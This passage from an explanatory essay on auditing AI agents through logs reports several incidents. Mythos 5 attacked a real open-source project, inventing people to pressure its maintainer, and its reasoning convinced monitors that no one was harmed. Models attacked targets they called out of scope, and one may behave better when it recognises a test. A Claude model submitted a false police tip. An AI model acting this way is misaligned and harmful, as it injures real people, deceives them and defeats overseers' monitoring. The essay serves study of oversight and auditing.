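Reruns also changed Anthropic's view of a model that had behaved comparatively well. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. Anthropic called this the behaviour it most wanted to see, and noted cautiously that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop unprompted, which would fit with more advanced models responding better.

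When the investigators reran that transcript from earlier points, the model usually carried on attacking. Anthropic now says stopping may have been "a lucky outcome". The original log was accurate and complete, but it recorded only one of several things the model could easily have done. As with the mathematician who publishes the best of ten sessions, one record doesn't show what usually happens, so an auditor who wants to know how an agent tends to behave has to run it many times.

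A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. The three models did similar things for what look like different reasons, and a list of their actions alone wouldn't have shown the difference.

Reasoning text can also make an audit worse. Anthropic tested new monitors that read reasoning text after a run to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A human or automated reviewer would do better to decide whether the actions would be acceptable on a real system before reading the model's reasons for them.

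### Where Anthropic and the UK institute differ

AISI's incident also involved Mythos 5, but AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. It ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as affected. This is consistent with AISI's count of ten, because the tenth run used an OpenAI model.

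AISI's investigators had the models' full reasoning text, which ordinary customers don't get. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary of earlier work that the agent was using at the time and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

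After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the investigators observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause harm. For some of them, the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the investigators worded the question.

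This is a serious problem for an auditor who interviews a model, because she may get sound answers about which actions would be wrong and still learn little about what the model does during a long task.

Both organisations found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why. In its September assessment, Anthropic suggested that changes to its training were responsible. In a simulated version of the original exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

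Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement in Opus 5.5, a later model, may have come from recognising the test. Its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be evaluating its conduct, and models that wrote this generally didn't attack. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often for the results to mean much.

Both explanations could be right, since training might make a model more careful and also better at spotting tests. Anthropic warns that its simulated results may not carry over to the real world. A model that has become more careful should behave well everywhere, but one that has learned to recognise tests may behave well only when it suspects one, much as people write differently when they know an auditor will read their chats. Logs from ordinary use would help to distinguish the two explanations,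 provided that reviewers judged what the model did and didn't rely on whether it had mentioned a test.

Neither organisation is a neutral judge, since Anthropic trained the model and AISI designed the exercise in which it misbehaved. Both have turned to METR for an independent review. AISI has been sharing its transcripts with METR. Anthropic's agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. Access to transcripts from other periods matters most, because the incident Anthropic missed was in records its first search had left out.

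### The false police tip

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this as one of several cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have.

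The model had been inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police had held a copy since July, but their system marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the homicide investigators. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

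This record was about as good as an auditor could hope for. It existed from the moment of the action, it included the instructions and the exact words, and an outside organisation held a second copy. But nobody read either copy for more than two months. If the tip had reached a detective, he might have spent weeks looking for an invented suspect while the explanation was in Anthropic's files.

Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar criticism of the security tests several organisations ran that summer. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI acknowledges in its report that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live.

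Both organisations have since changed their practice. UK AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it now monitors evaluations in real time and controls internet access more tightly. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. Anthropic also tested new monitors that can block an agent while it works, and found that they reliably caught the behaviour in its earlier incidents.

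Unlike a log, a monitor of this kind can prevent harm. But every false alarm interrupts somebody's work, so there will be strong pressure to make the monitor less sensitive. Auditors still need the log to find out what the monitor let through.

### Auditors who accept the AI's assessment

Software can also help human auditors look for failures and write them up. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 71 people who tried to make an AI shopping assistant give harmful or misleading answers. Each person worked both with and without AI help. One AI agent suggested things to try, another pointed out possible failures in the assistant's answers, and a third drafted the report. The people decided what counted as a failure and what to submit.

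With this help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Individual auditors also tried a broader range of approaches, although the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next.

The auditors' judgement was less independent, and they frequently accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. They may have been right to do so, since an auditor should accept a correct assessment. But a signed report looks like the work of someone who examined the evidence, when the auditor may only have read a draft. There is a similar doubt about the clinicians who upheld nearly every error they saw in the AI scribes' notes.

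A firm could find out whether its auditors are checking the AI's work by planting transcripts with known correct verdicts among the real ones. If the AI wrongly clears a planted transcript and the auditor clears it too, her approval adds nothing to the AI's. She could also write down her own verdict before seeing the AI's, although this would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

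Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI and would have to act on such reports. The interviewees wanted to know which areas the audit had covered and whether they could reproduce each failure after trying to fix it, and they wanted the auditing agents themselves evaluated. A list of failures doesn't include this information, so the auditor needs to keep a log of the audit, including what the AI suggested, what she rejected and which parts of the system nobody tested.

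### When several agents agree

Agents increasingly work in teams. Suppose the hospital uses one agent to calculate the falls in waiting times, another to check them and a third to write the report. The log may contain approvals of 2019 as the start year from all three, but these count as corroboration only if the agents looked at the evidence separately.

Zhu and colleagues studied this in medical systems whose agents play different specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. From 3,600 logs they identified ten common ways the discussions went wrong, and two clinical experts tested the list on further logs. The team then used its AI auditor to look for these failures in 14,400 cases across six system designs.

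| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their first views instead of going back to the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent did not use the specialist knowledge its role called for | 42.7% |
| The final answer gave too much weight to one agent's role | 28.8% |
| An agent stated facts that the case did not support | 16.6% |
| A wrong consensus overrode a correct minority | 5.1% |

The first figure probably makes the discussions look worse than they were. A case counted if the failure occurred anywhere in it, and an agent may have repeated its first view because that view was right. The auditor was also somewhat stricter than the medical experts. The last figure is the most worrying, because in those cases at least one agent had the right answer and the team discarded it. A doctor who saw only the agreed conclusion would not know that any agent had dissented.

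Deference to one agent's role also became more common as discussions went on, rising from 35% at the first attempt to combine the agents' views to 69% by the third. Longer discussion may not have caused this increase, because cases that reach a third attempt may be harder. Still, an auditor has reason not to treat a long discussion as a sign of careful checking.

With full logs, agreement among agents is easier to test than agreement in a committee. For the waiting-times report, the auditor could see whether the checking agent had opened the hospital's data or had only read the first agent's summary. If it had read only the summary, its approval would be worth very little. To check this, she would need the logs of every agent, including any started by other agents, and a record of which agent gave each instruction.

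### Logging duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can afford a loan. The logging requirements are split across three articles.

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it operates.
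- **Article 19** requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and requires them to monitor its operation.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

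The Act lists specific items to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant. The three articles do not require providers to keep reasoning text or stated reasons, or to record what a person did before accepting the system's output.

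A draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to fill in some of the detail. It sets out common requirements and a shared way to describe logged events, which would help an auditor combine records from several companies' agents. It is designed for use alongside an organisation's risk management, so what gets logged will still depend partly on which risks the organisation has foreseen. Anthropic's testing before release, for example, hadn't led the company to expect behaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5.

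Much of the work discussed here would fall outside these rules. An agent that drafts a report on waiting times is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether the exemption covers an exercise that was meant to be sealed off but had contact with the outside world.

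The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic found the January incident in August, more than six months after it happened. A company that deleted its logs as soon as the minimum period ended would no longer have had the logs from the incident.
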